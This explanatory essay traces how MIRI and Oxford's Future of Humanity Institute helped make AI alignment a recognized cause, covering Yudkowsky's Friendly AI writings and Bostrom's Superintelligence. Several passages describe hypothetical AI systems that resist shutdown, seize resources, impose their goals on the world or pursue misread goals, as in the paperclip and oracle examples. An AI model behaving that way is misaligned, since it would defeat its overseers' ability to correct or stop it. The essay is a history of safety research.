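# Who made AI alignment a priority: MIRI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute?

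## The two organizations and the rise of AI alignment as a cause

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. In 2000, the people who worried about it were mostly readers of a few internet mailing lists. By 2017, work on alignment had large donors, full-time researchers and staff inside companies that build advanced AI. Two small organizations usually get the credit for this change. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded in 2000 under another name. The other is the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005 and which closed in 2024. Which did more to make alignment a priority, and did either matter as much as its admirers think?

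It is not obvious whether MIRI or FHI made AI alignment a priority, partly because the two groups worked side by side. For example, both are linked to the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which opened in November 2006. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, by longtime FHI researcher Anders Sandberg (2024), counts the blog as FHI outreach and notes that it became a seed for LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of alignment took place. MIRI's history page traces LessWrong to the posts that Yudkowsky wrote to build up the field. Both accounts are accurate, since Yudkowsky's posts ran on the blog that FHI had helped to start.

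MIRI says it was the first organization to work on the alignment of superhuman AI as a technical problem, and that it played "a central role in building the field." The closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is more modest, listing alignment as one of ten ideas that the institute helped to germinate. Sandberg concedes that FHI was not the only early actor on many of its topics, and that outside associates often did most of the field-building. Insiders wrote both accounts, and Sandberg warns that his is neither unbiased nor complete.

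Knowing who first described the problem does little to settle who made it a priority. The *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the moral consequences of automation and a 1965 paper in which the British statistician I. J. Good discussed machines more intelligent than any person. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. The chronology lists no organization devoted to the problem until 2000. Events that neither group controlled also complicate the dispute. Machine learning, the method behind modern AI, advanced in the 2010s at a pace that surprised even specialists, and new funders and institutes took up the subject during the same years.

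### Alignment, Friendly AI and the control problem

The standard illustration of the problem comes from a paper Bostrom published in 2003. Suppose a factory owner gives a very capable AI system a single goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The system has a reason to acquire steel, electricity, land and money, because these help it make more paperclips. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. The problem arises without any malfunction or malice, because the goal leaves out everything else the owner cares about. Greater intelligence makes the problem worse, because a more capable system can find more ways to make paperclips.

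Yudkowsky's early name for a solution was "Friendly AI," meaning AI that is reliably good for humanity. Bostrom wrote instead about the "control problem" of how to keep a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, from acting against its makers' interests. The term "alignment" came last and, according to MIRI, dates from more than a decade after the institute took up the problem.

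The terms overlap but are not equivalent. An AI that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned with its user, but it would not be Friendly. A superintelligence confined to a sealed computer and allowed only to answer questions might be under control even if its goals were badly wrong, an arrangement FHI researchers studied in a 2012 paper. In practice, most writers moved from one term to the next while discussing much the same worry, so a search of the early record for "alignment" will miss most of it. "AI safety" is broader and covers any work on reducing risks from AI, so a total of AI safety funding may include grants for work other than alignment.

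### The Singularity Institute, later MIRI

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) on 27 July 2000. The "singularity" was the moment when machines would overtake human intelligence and the future would become unpredictable. The founders belonged to a circle of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to exceed human biological limits. The circle conducted much of its business by email. For early 2000, the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Yudkowsky's essay "The Singularitarian Principles" and the first message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and threats to human survival.

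MIRI, originally called SIAI, was founded to speed up the development of AI, according to its history page. The page adds that Yudkowsky realized only between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a machine with human values would be a problem. Most of the institute's research then turned to that problem. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the purpose SIAI gave in its tax filings from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence." The early use of "Friendly" is weak evidence that the founders already saw the danger, because the word then described a machine they wanted to build quickly.

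SIAI changed its name to MIRI in 2013, and from then until 2018 it focused its research on the mathematical foundations of alignment. MIRI now holds that its efforts failed, that the alignment problem is not on track to be solved in time, and that AI development should stop until it is solved.

MIRI, based in Berkeley, California, is a 501(c)(3) organization, a tax-exempt American charity whose donors can deduct their gifts. It isn't part of a university, so it has relied on donations and hasn't needed an academic panel's approval to hire someone or pursue a topic. The investor Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were key funders of the small group of organizations in this field before 2013. MIRI grew considerably after that year. By July 2022 it had received over $14.7 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry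 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI was a research group within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Bostrom set it up in 2005, at first for three years, to study what its staff called big-picture questions for human civilization. James Martin, a technology writer and philanthropist, funded it through the Oxford school named after him. According to Sandberg, the Martin School provided 60 percent of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors provided 20 percent each. FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years and about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic.

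FHI's first major project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, such as using drugs to improve memory or concentration. Staff had discussed the risk of extinction from AI for years, but Sandberg writes that it was not yet a core part of their academic research. That changed from about 2010, as the enhancement work wound down and Bostrom wrote more about AI. SIAI had AI in its name from the start, while FHI took it up as one of several dangers, including pandemics and nuclear war.

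The university gave FHI a respected name but also imposed conditions. In the early years, researchers felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize as academic work, and they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Open Philanthropy later eased that pressure with £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 money came from what was then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. The faculty's limits on hiring left much of the funding unspent. One administrator invented a joke unit of effort, "the Oxford," equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and declined in late 2023 to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

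### Chronology, 2000–2017

The dates below come from the *Timeline of AI safety* and from Sandberg.

- July 2000: Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found SIAI.
- June 2001: Yudkowsky publishes the first full version of *Creating Friendly AI*.
- 2003: Bostrom publishes "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence," with the paperclip example.
- 2005: Bostrom founds FHI.
- November 2006: *Overcoming Bias* opens.
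- 2008: Bostrom and Milan Ćirković bring out the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky.
- 2009: Bostrom begins a book on risks to human survival, whose chapter on AI outgrows the rest.
- January 2011: FHI holds its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind speaks.
- 2011–2012: FHI hires Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers.
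- 2013: SIAI becomes MIRI.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, the book that had begun as a chapter.
- 2014: The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, opens.
- 2015: FLI holds a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and makes its first round of AI safety grants.
- 2015: OpenAI starts work, with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area.
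- 2016: Dario Amodei and colleagues publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety."
- 2016: The Center for Human-Compatible AI opens in Berkeley.
- 2017: FLI holds a second conference, at Asilomar in California.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy makes grants of $30 million to OpenAI, $3.75 million to MIRI and £1.6 million to FHI.

### When a worry becomes a recognized cause

A problem is a recognized cause once it has dedicated money, full-time researchers and teams at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These signs need separate treatment because they appeared at different times. SIAI already devoted most of its research to alignment in the early 2000s, when hardly anyone else did. Substantial grants began only in 2015, and safety work at OpenAI increased in 2016. A group could have inspired many of the early researchers but had little to do with the largest grants, or won over donors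 without changing what any engineer at those companies worked on.

Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking both drew attention to the dangers of AI in 2014. Such publicity matters to the question of who made alignment a priority only where it led someone to give money, take up the research or hire a team.

On all of these measures the cause is now well established. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The first round of the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute, drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.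 *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei, by then chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that the company had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the model's alignment, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work.

There are three main views of how AI alignment became a priority. Some people credit MIRI, arguing that Yudkowsky and his institute worked on the problem when almost nobody else would, and drew in the people who later brought it to donors and laboratories. Others credit FHI, arguing that the worry remained fringe until Bostrom and his colleagues gave it academic standing and a book that influential people read. Still others credit neither, arguing that the rapid progress of AI, together with other funders,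 organizers and researchers, would have made alignment a priority anyway.

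## The case for Yudkowsky and MIRI

Supporters of MIRI point to the years before *Superintelligence*, when very few people wrote about the dangers of advanced AI and fewer still made a career of it. Their argument has four premises:

1. SIAI was the first organization devoted to the problem.
2. Yudkowsky described the problem at length years before it was respectable to do so.
3. His writing and SIAI's events gathered many of the people who later funded and staffed the field.
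4. Bostrom's 2014 book brought that case to a wider audience.

If all this is right, Bostrom made famous a cause that already had a theory, a vocabulary and a following. The case depends mostly on the claim that Yudkowsky and MIRI gathered that following. If nobody had acted on Yudkowsky's warning, he would still belong in the history of the idea, but he would not have made alignment a priority.

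### Friendly AI, 2001–2004

The Singularity Institute released its first long treatment of the alignment problem within a year of opening. It announced a draft by email to "the academic and futurist communities," and Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians list, a forum for transhumanists, that he was circulating it "in the community first." A short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), appeared that May on the website of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist with a much larger audience.

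The full version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), followed in June. It defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. Yudkowsky expected such systems to improve themselves far past the human level, perhaps very quickly. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is weak or misinformed. He advised designers to assume that they could not restrain the AI by force, and held that safety had to come from its goals. Much of the document argues against picturing an AI as a resentful human. Yudkowsky reasoned that selfishness is a product of evolution, so there was no reason to expect it in a machine that did not evolve.

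The tone was hopeful. Yudkowsky considered a skeptic's story in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He replied that everybody who hears the story immediately recognizes this behavior as unfriendly. An AI that fully shared that understanding might need no compromises in its design.

Three years later he was gloomier. Yudkowsky (2004) warned in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The AI would meet its designers' specification, but they would lose everything they wanted. Yudkowsky thought that keeping an AI's goal stable while it rewrote its own code was fairly straightforward, at least in theory, and that the hard part was finding a kind of goal that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity.

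The essay also proposed a goal for AI that went beyond following requests. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A defeats his purpose. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what humankind would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster," and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed, and would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes were too chaotic to work out, it would leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

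These texts had few readers, mostly people who already expected superintelligent machines. *Creating Friendly AI* carried endorsements from Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, and Eric Drexler, who was known for his writing on nanotechnology. Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that SIAI had overlooked the role of politics in making AI safe. He quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable."

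### The chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Yudkowsky's first big chance to reach academic readers was his chapter for the 2008 volume that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. In a draft finished two years earlier, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that there were "no existing major works to cite" on this topic. He was exaggerating somewhat, though the literature was certainly tiny. Hibbard's book had come out in 2002 and Bostrom's paperclip paper in 2003, and Yudkowsky thanked both men for their comments on the draft.

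In the chapter, Yudkowsky explains why people misjudge AI. We predict what other people will do by consulting our own minds, which works because all humans share the same mental machinery but fails for anything else. Covers of old science fiction magazines showed insect-like monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant bug would find a human attractive. Yudkowsky thought people make the same mistake when they assume that an AI will naturally be kind or hostile.

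He called a related error the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake." A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it does not follow that the future will be full of them, because the AI would first have to want to bake them. Likewise, even if a powerful AI could wipe out humanity or cure diseases, it does not follow that it will. The outcome depends on which AI people build. Civil engineers cannot say whether an arbitrary structure will hold 30 tons, but they can design a bridge that does. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to do the same, and he described two ways they could fail. Their program might not work the way they believed, or it might work perfectly but pursue the wrong goal.

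Yudkowsky's chapter reached the mainstream of the field through the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They summarize his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*. A textbook mention is not a research program, but it meant that AI students could come across the idea in their coursework.

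Yudkowsky remained an outsider who never attended college. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist recalls that a 2008 interview went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. This supports the claim that Yudkowsky was working on the subject before it was respectable, and suggests why he needed other people's platforms.

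### The Sequences

Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of blog posts, which readers call the Sequences, first on *Overcoming Bias* and then on LessWrong. He believed that AI might end the world, yet he spent years writing posts that were often about other subjects, such as probability, evolution, bias and how clever people talk themselves into mistaken beliefs.

Davis (2025), a longtime reader writing to the journalist Cade Metz, says Yudkowsky had to "back up" and teach a way of thinking first, because educated people who heard about superintelligence tended to treat it as religious prophecy. In the Sequences, Yudkowsky taught readers that they could put a probability on an event that has never happened, as a forecaster does for rain, and that a claim's resemblance to science fiction is no evidence against it. A reader who accepts both points can still think an AI catastrophe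 is unlikely, but has to give reasons. Davis adds that Kurzweil was promoting the singularity to a larger public at the time and did not inspire a movement in the same way. One comparison proves little, and Davis is a participant looking back after 17 years. Still, his account fits the strategy that MIRI (2024) describes for about 2006 to 2012, when its main aim was to build communities concerned with threats to human survival and with better reasoning in general.

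The blog's readers included Shane Legg, who replied to Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) two years before co-founding DeepMind. Legg thought it would take longer to solve Friendliness than to build the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on safety first was unlikely to be the first to build one. He also doubted that anyone could solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design to study. Another commenter called Yudkowsky's approach "batty as hell." That autumn Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog over whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake everyone else. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

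Legg's comment is good evidence that Yudkowsky's writing reached people who went on to build AI, though poor evidence that he persuaded them, since Legg was explaining why he disagreed.

### The Singularity Summits and a Harry Potter novel

SIAI also brought people together in person at the Singularity Summit, a conference it held every year from 2006 to 2012. The talks were only part of the attraction. Davis did not attend the 2008 summit in San Jose, but he went to the *Overcoming Bias* meetup afterwards, where he met Michael Vassar, who became SIAI's president the following year. When Metz asked Davis why he had joined the community then, Davis replied that "founding" might be a better word.

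According to an article cited in Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Legg first encountered the idea of human-level AI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and DeepMind was founded after Yudkowsky made an introduction to Thiel. If so, Yudkowsky contributed to the origins of one of the most important AI companies, but this doesn't show that he made alignment a priority there.

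According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI sold the summit after the 2012 event to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, and cut back on public outreach in 2013. It had given up its main gathering before the first large grants for AI safety arrived.

An unlikely recruiting tool was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction that Yudkowsky published online in installments from 2010 to 2015. Its Harry, raised by a scientist, arrives at school determined to run experiments on magic. The story hardly mentions AI, but it dramatizes the habits of thought that the Sequences teach, and Yudkowsky used his notes to readers to direct those who were curious to LessWrong. Some funders evidently believed that it worked. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, approved $28,000 to give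 copies to winners of mathematics olympiads. The grant shows what the movement thought of the novel, but a count of researchers who came to the field by reading it would be stronger evidence of its influence.

### From LessWrong to *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is only partly an academic restatement of Yudkowsky's case. It discusses coherent extrapolated volition at length and credits Yudkowsky with the proposal, so many readers first met Yudkowsky's ideas there. But Bostrom had been publishing on the subject since before FHI existed, and the book came out of five years of his own research. Even if every idea in it had come from Yudkowsky, the book's success would still be partly Bostrom's doing, because getting powerful people to read an argument is also a contribution.

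### How MIRI describes its role now

MIRI claims a large part in creating the field of AI alignment but has a low opinion of what the field became. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalls that from 2013 it tried to ensure that alignment research done elsewhere "got off to a good start." It describes most alignment research to date as irrelevant, and admits that its own work has made little progress relative to what the problem demands. MIRI also takes little credit for the change in public opinion in 2023. It calls the statements of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of machine learning, "pivotal," and mentions an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* as one of several welcome surprises.

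By then the organization had turned to policy and public communication. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. In a conversation with Metz that Davis transcribed, Vassar pointed to a copy and said that everybody's goal "all the time" had been to get people to check whether a few simple arguments held up. He also said that Yudkowsky's reputation had risen much faster than Kurzweil's without a similar record of successful predictions.

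Vassar's version is too simple. The book is evidence of what MIRI wants now, but MIRI had a different goal in its early years. The book appeared eight years after alignment had gained funders, researchers and laboratory teams.

### SIAI's change of mission

SIAI, as MIRI was then called, began by trying to bring about the advanced AI it now warns against. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) gives the founding premise as the belief that creating Friendly AI would do a great deal of good, as does a profile that MIRI (2014) wrote for a book on effective altruism. Ten years later, MIRI said the founders had wanted to speed up the development of AI because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. The later account is less flattering and agrees better with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, so it is probably closer to the truth.

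Yudkowsky dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would have done. He had "proposed and intended to build the gun," he wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, and to point it at his own head. *Creating Friendly AI* came between MIRI's founding and this reversal. In 2001 he already wrote that the future of humanity was at stake, but by his own account he did not yet feel that failure was possible.

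The objection moves the date SIAI became an alignment organization from 2000 to between 2001 and 2003. SIAI still came first, at least two years before FHI opened and at least seven before FHI made AI a main subject of research.

More awkwardly, SIAI still planned to build a superintelligence after 2003, though it now meant to build a safe one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky imagined raising the money, solving the technical problems and launching a superintelligence before anyone else could finish a careless one. The plan lasted for years. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build a superintelligence itself, and in early 2013 the two negotiated a compromise for the bylaws. The new mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact," whoever created it.

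Dai thinks the plan was a bad one even given what people knew at the time, since a small team working fast and in secret could easily miss a fatal mistake. He had told SIAI in 2004 that it might do more good by publicizing the dangers. One person who replied to Dai said that Yudkowsky's attempt to build Friendly AI probably had little effect on anyone, but that his public warnings about the risk helped create the field of alignment. The same person thought the warnings may also have hastened the race to build advanced AI by convincing people that it was possible. This seems right, so the plan's failure does little to weaken MIRI's claim, because if Yudkowsky helped make alignment a priority, he did it by writing and talking.

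Yudkowsky also did not expect to succeed by winning over the AI industry. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him saying that he "never held out much hope" of showing his results to some random project on the verge of disaster and making its AI safe. In his view, its builders would need to have cared about safety from the start. He did not have in mind a safety team inside an ordinary AI company, which is one mark of a recognized cause.

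### Oxford's share of the platform

The other objection is that Yudkowsky built his following with Oxford's help. *Overcoming Bias*, where he wrote most of the Sequences, was partly an Oxford project, and LessWrong grew out of it. His best-known academic chapter appeared in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, which Sandberg calls a milestone in building an academic community around such dangers. He and Bostrom also wrote a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, under the names of both institutes.

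The *Timeline of AI safety* credits Hanson with starting the blog and doesn't mention FHI, though Hanson, a professor at George Mason University, was also a research associate of FHI. Oxford lent its name and some early contributors to the blog. But LessWrong grew from Yudkowsky's posts, and he could have published them elsewhere. He had been writing for mailing lists since before SIAI existed, and anyone could start a blog in 2006. FHI probably brought him readers sooner than he would have found them alone, and perhaps more academic ones.

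Yudkowsky owed a good deal of his standing among academics to Bostrom. As a self-taught writer with no degree, he could not easily have placed a 40-page chapter on superintelligence with Oxford University Press on his own, and this was the chapter that Russell and Norvig cited in their textbook.

MIRI shares the credit for its main platform and for making the subject respectable, so its separate claim is narrower than its admirers suggest. It can claim to have built a readership that hardly anyone else was trying to create. These readers, many of them young and technically trained, had come to see AI catastrophe as a practical problem several years before *Superintelligence* appeared. The importance of this depends on how many of these readers went on to give money, do research or take jobs in AI companies, and on whether Bostrom would have reached them anyway.

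## The case for Bostrom and FHI

Supporters of FHI argue that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, let people who had ignored warnings about AI discuss them without embarrassment, because it was a long, systematic book by an Oxford philosopher. They can accept nearly all of the case for MIRI. Yudkowsky was early and won devoted readers, but in 2013 an AI professor or a rich donor could still dismiss the subject without giving a reason. FHI's papers, surveys of experts and conferences had prepared people for the book, and both attention and money increased soon after it came out.

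The hardest part to establish is that the book caused the increase. AI was improving fast at the time, so some of the attention would have come anyway.

### A subject for cranks

There is good evidence that AI researchers knew of the concern before 2014 and set it aside. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist, became president of the field's main professional association in 2007 and convened a meeting at Asilomar, California, on what might go wrong with AI. Khatchadourian (2015) reports in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, that most participants were skeptical of an "intelligence explosion," I. J. Good's idea that a machine able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who helped organize the discussion, recalled the general attitude as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen." The group decided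 that nearer problems deserved more attention. David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term questions, was less comfortable and did not want to say he was 99 percent certain that people were safe for fifty years.

Bostrom told Khatchadourian that serious academics stayed away from the subject for fear of looking like crackpots, because "cranks", science fiction writers and the popular media had traditionally occupied it. If Bostrom was right, a scholar with a university post and a respected publisher could make the subject respectable to academics in a way that Yudkowsky could not, however good Yudkowsky's arguments were.

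Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes an academic from another department whose impression was that Oxford's philosophers "didn't have much regard for" FHI. Few people outside Oxford would have known this. A donor in California saw the university's name, so the institute could still benefit from Oxford's prestige.

### Surveys and conferences, 2011–2013

FHI began bringing AI researchers together more than three years before the book appeared. Its Winter Intelligence Conference of January 2011 covered much more than the dangers of AI, so a scientist could attend without endorsing any view about the end of the world. According to an extract from the conference report in the LessWrong discussion *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, one speaker asked what makes a group intelligent and another asked why high cognitive ability seems to benefit a person's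 society more than the person. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a well-known AI researcher, spoke about what theoretical computer science might reveal about creativity and consciousness.

The organizers also polled the audience, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. The poll asked when a machine would be able to replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. It received 35 replies, a response rate of about 41 percent. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance by 2028, a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2150. Many respondents put a lot of weight on both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" consequences. The poll also asked how likely IBM's Watson computer was to beat the human champions at *Jeopardy!* the next month. The median estimate was 64.5 percent, and Watson won.

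Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt." The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on machine intelligence, and some had come in groups that probably shared opinions. In his final report, Sandberg credits FHI with pioneering systematic surveys of experts on the future of AI, but in their 2011 paper he and Bostrom compared their results with two earlier polls, one of them from a 2009 conference. FHI's contribution was to repeat the surveys. In a later poll by Bostrom, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was again 2050. He told Khatchadourian that it was therefore "not a ridiculous prospect" that such AI could arrive within the lifetime of people already alive. Even this modest claim was hard to reconcile with the view that the subject belonged to science fiction.

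In December 2012 FHI held another conference, on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. It began immediately after the annual conference of researchers trying to build AGI, also in Oxford, according to PhilEvents' announcement, *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)*. Those researchers could stay two more days to discuss what AGI might do. In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. The keynote speaker was Stuart Russell, who later became one of Bostrom's strongest supporters among AI researchers.

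FHI was also creating jobs. In January 2012 Sandberg (2012) forwarded an advertisement for a three-year research fellowship on machine superintelligence to the Extropians' mailing list. The fellowship paid £29,099 to £39,107 and let its holder study the subject full time as an Oxford employee. But the choice of mailing list also shows that FHI was still looking for candidates in the transhumanist circles that had produced SIAI.

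### How Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*

The book Bostrom began in 2009 was about existential risk, his term for threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. He sketched chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology, among other dangers. According to Khatchadourian, many of these came to seem less compelling while the AI chapter kept growing, and Bostrom eventually pasted it into a new file. He had an early manuscript ready to circulate at the January 2011 conference. Over the next three years, an AGI study group at FHI discussed the work in progress, and its members wrote their own papers on questions that came up.

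FHI gave Bostrom time as well as critics. Ough (2025) notes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book about people who work on global dangers, that FHI did not require its staff to teach. Few philosophers could have spent five years writing a book about machines that did not exist, with colleagues whose job was to study the same subject.

SIAI's researchers also contributed to Bostrom's book, though he was its sole author. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion from before the book's publication, a commenter familiar with SIAI's work described "thousands upon thousands of hours of dialogue" among researchers at the two institutes and others. Most of this work was unpublished. The commenter added that much of SIAI and FHI's strategy work from the previous five years was "thankfully" going into the book.

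### The argument of the book

Bostrom opens with an unfinished fable about some sparrows who decide that an owl's help would make life easier, so they go looking for an owl's egg. One sparrow suggests learning how to tame an owl first, but the others think that finding an egg will be hard enough and leave the taming for later.

Bostrom then argues that superintelligence is possible and might arrive this century. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) lists the routes Bostrom considers, including simulating a human brain on a computer, improving human genes and connecting brains to machines. Bostrom thinks AI is the most likely route, because a program has advantages a brain lacks. Its owners can copy it, edit it and give it more memory. He treats expert forecasts with caution, and concludes only that human-level AI has a fair chance of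 arriving by the middle of the century.

The next question is how quickly an AI might go from human level to far beyond it. Bostrom expresses the speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

"Optimization power" is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and "recalcitrance" is the difficulty of improving it further. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Past a "crossover point," the AI supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the AI becomes more capable. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is steady. Bostrom does not rule out a slow rise, but he thinks people should take a fast or moderate one seriously. In either of those cases, a single project could get so far ahead of its rivals that its AI could impose its goals on the whole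 world.

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, since intelligence is only the ability to achieve goals. Brundage gives the example of someone as clever as Einstein whose only ambition is to count the blades of grass in a yard. This would be very odd in a human, but it isn't contradictory, and engineers could build a machine that way. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" extends the lesson of the paperclip example to nearly any final goal. An AI will usually achieve its goal more fully if it survives, keeps that goal unchanged, becomes smarter, improves its technology and acquires resources.

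If both theses are true, a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would probably be a disaster for humanity. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, gave an example much like Yudkowsky's smiley faces. In it, an AI told to keep everyone safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips."

Bostrom spends much of the rest of the book on possible safeguards, and finds problems with most of the obvious ones. For example, he pointed out to Khatchadourian that even an "oracle" that only answers questions might contain processes that pursue goals. If asked whether a DeLorean car could become a time machine, it might try to acquire a DeLorean to test the idea. Bostrom found no solution that anyone could put into practice soon, which was a reason to begin the research early. In the last chapters he recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up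 protective ones, and says people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage thought these chapters lacked concrete proposals, such as a way to get competing companies to cooperate.

Critics who engaged with the details mostly disputed the fast rise. Brundage describes three such objections. Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so there is "no one place to improve it" and no way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace, using funding as a measure of effort, found surprisingly little evidence that greater effort speeds up a technology. Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might stall AI research or, in terms of Bostrom's fraction, that recalcitrance might rise faster than the effort to overcome it.

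These are serious objections to the idea of one AI suddenly taking over the world, but they weaken the claims about goals less. An AI that improves slowly can still have the wrong goal, though its makers would have more time to notice and correct it. Bostrom himself warned that many of his points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

### Bestseller and "Frankenstein complex"

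*Superintelligence* was an unlikely popular success. According to a *Financial Times* profile of FHI, the book caused an immediate stir among academics and, "more surprisingly," reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. In blurbs reproduced by the bookseller NHBS, the *Sunday Telegraph* calls it a "damn hard read," and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson says "every intelligent person" should read it.

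The most famous endorsement came in August 2014, when Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and described AI as "potentially more dangerous than nukes." The following May, The Register introduced Bostrom to readers in an article titled *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising* (2015). The headline implies that the book gave Musk his fear, but his recommendation shows only that he thought it worth reading. Bill Gates also recommended the book, and during a talk in China he said of people who saw no problem with superintelligent AI, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit regarded it as important.

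Brundage, then at Arizona State University, called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "by far the best work on these issues to date." He thought Bostrom had decisively refuted the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet, which Bostrom calls the null hypothesis. He also complained that newspaper columnists missed Bostrom's point when they cited the limits of current AI. Bostrom had argued that the safety problem might take decades to solve, so work on it needed to start before superintelligent machines existed.

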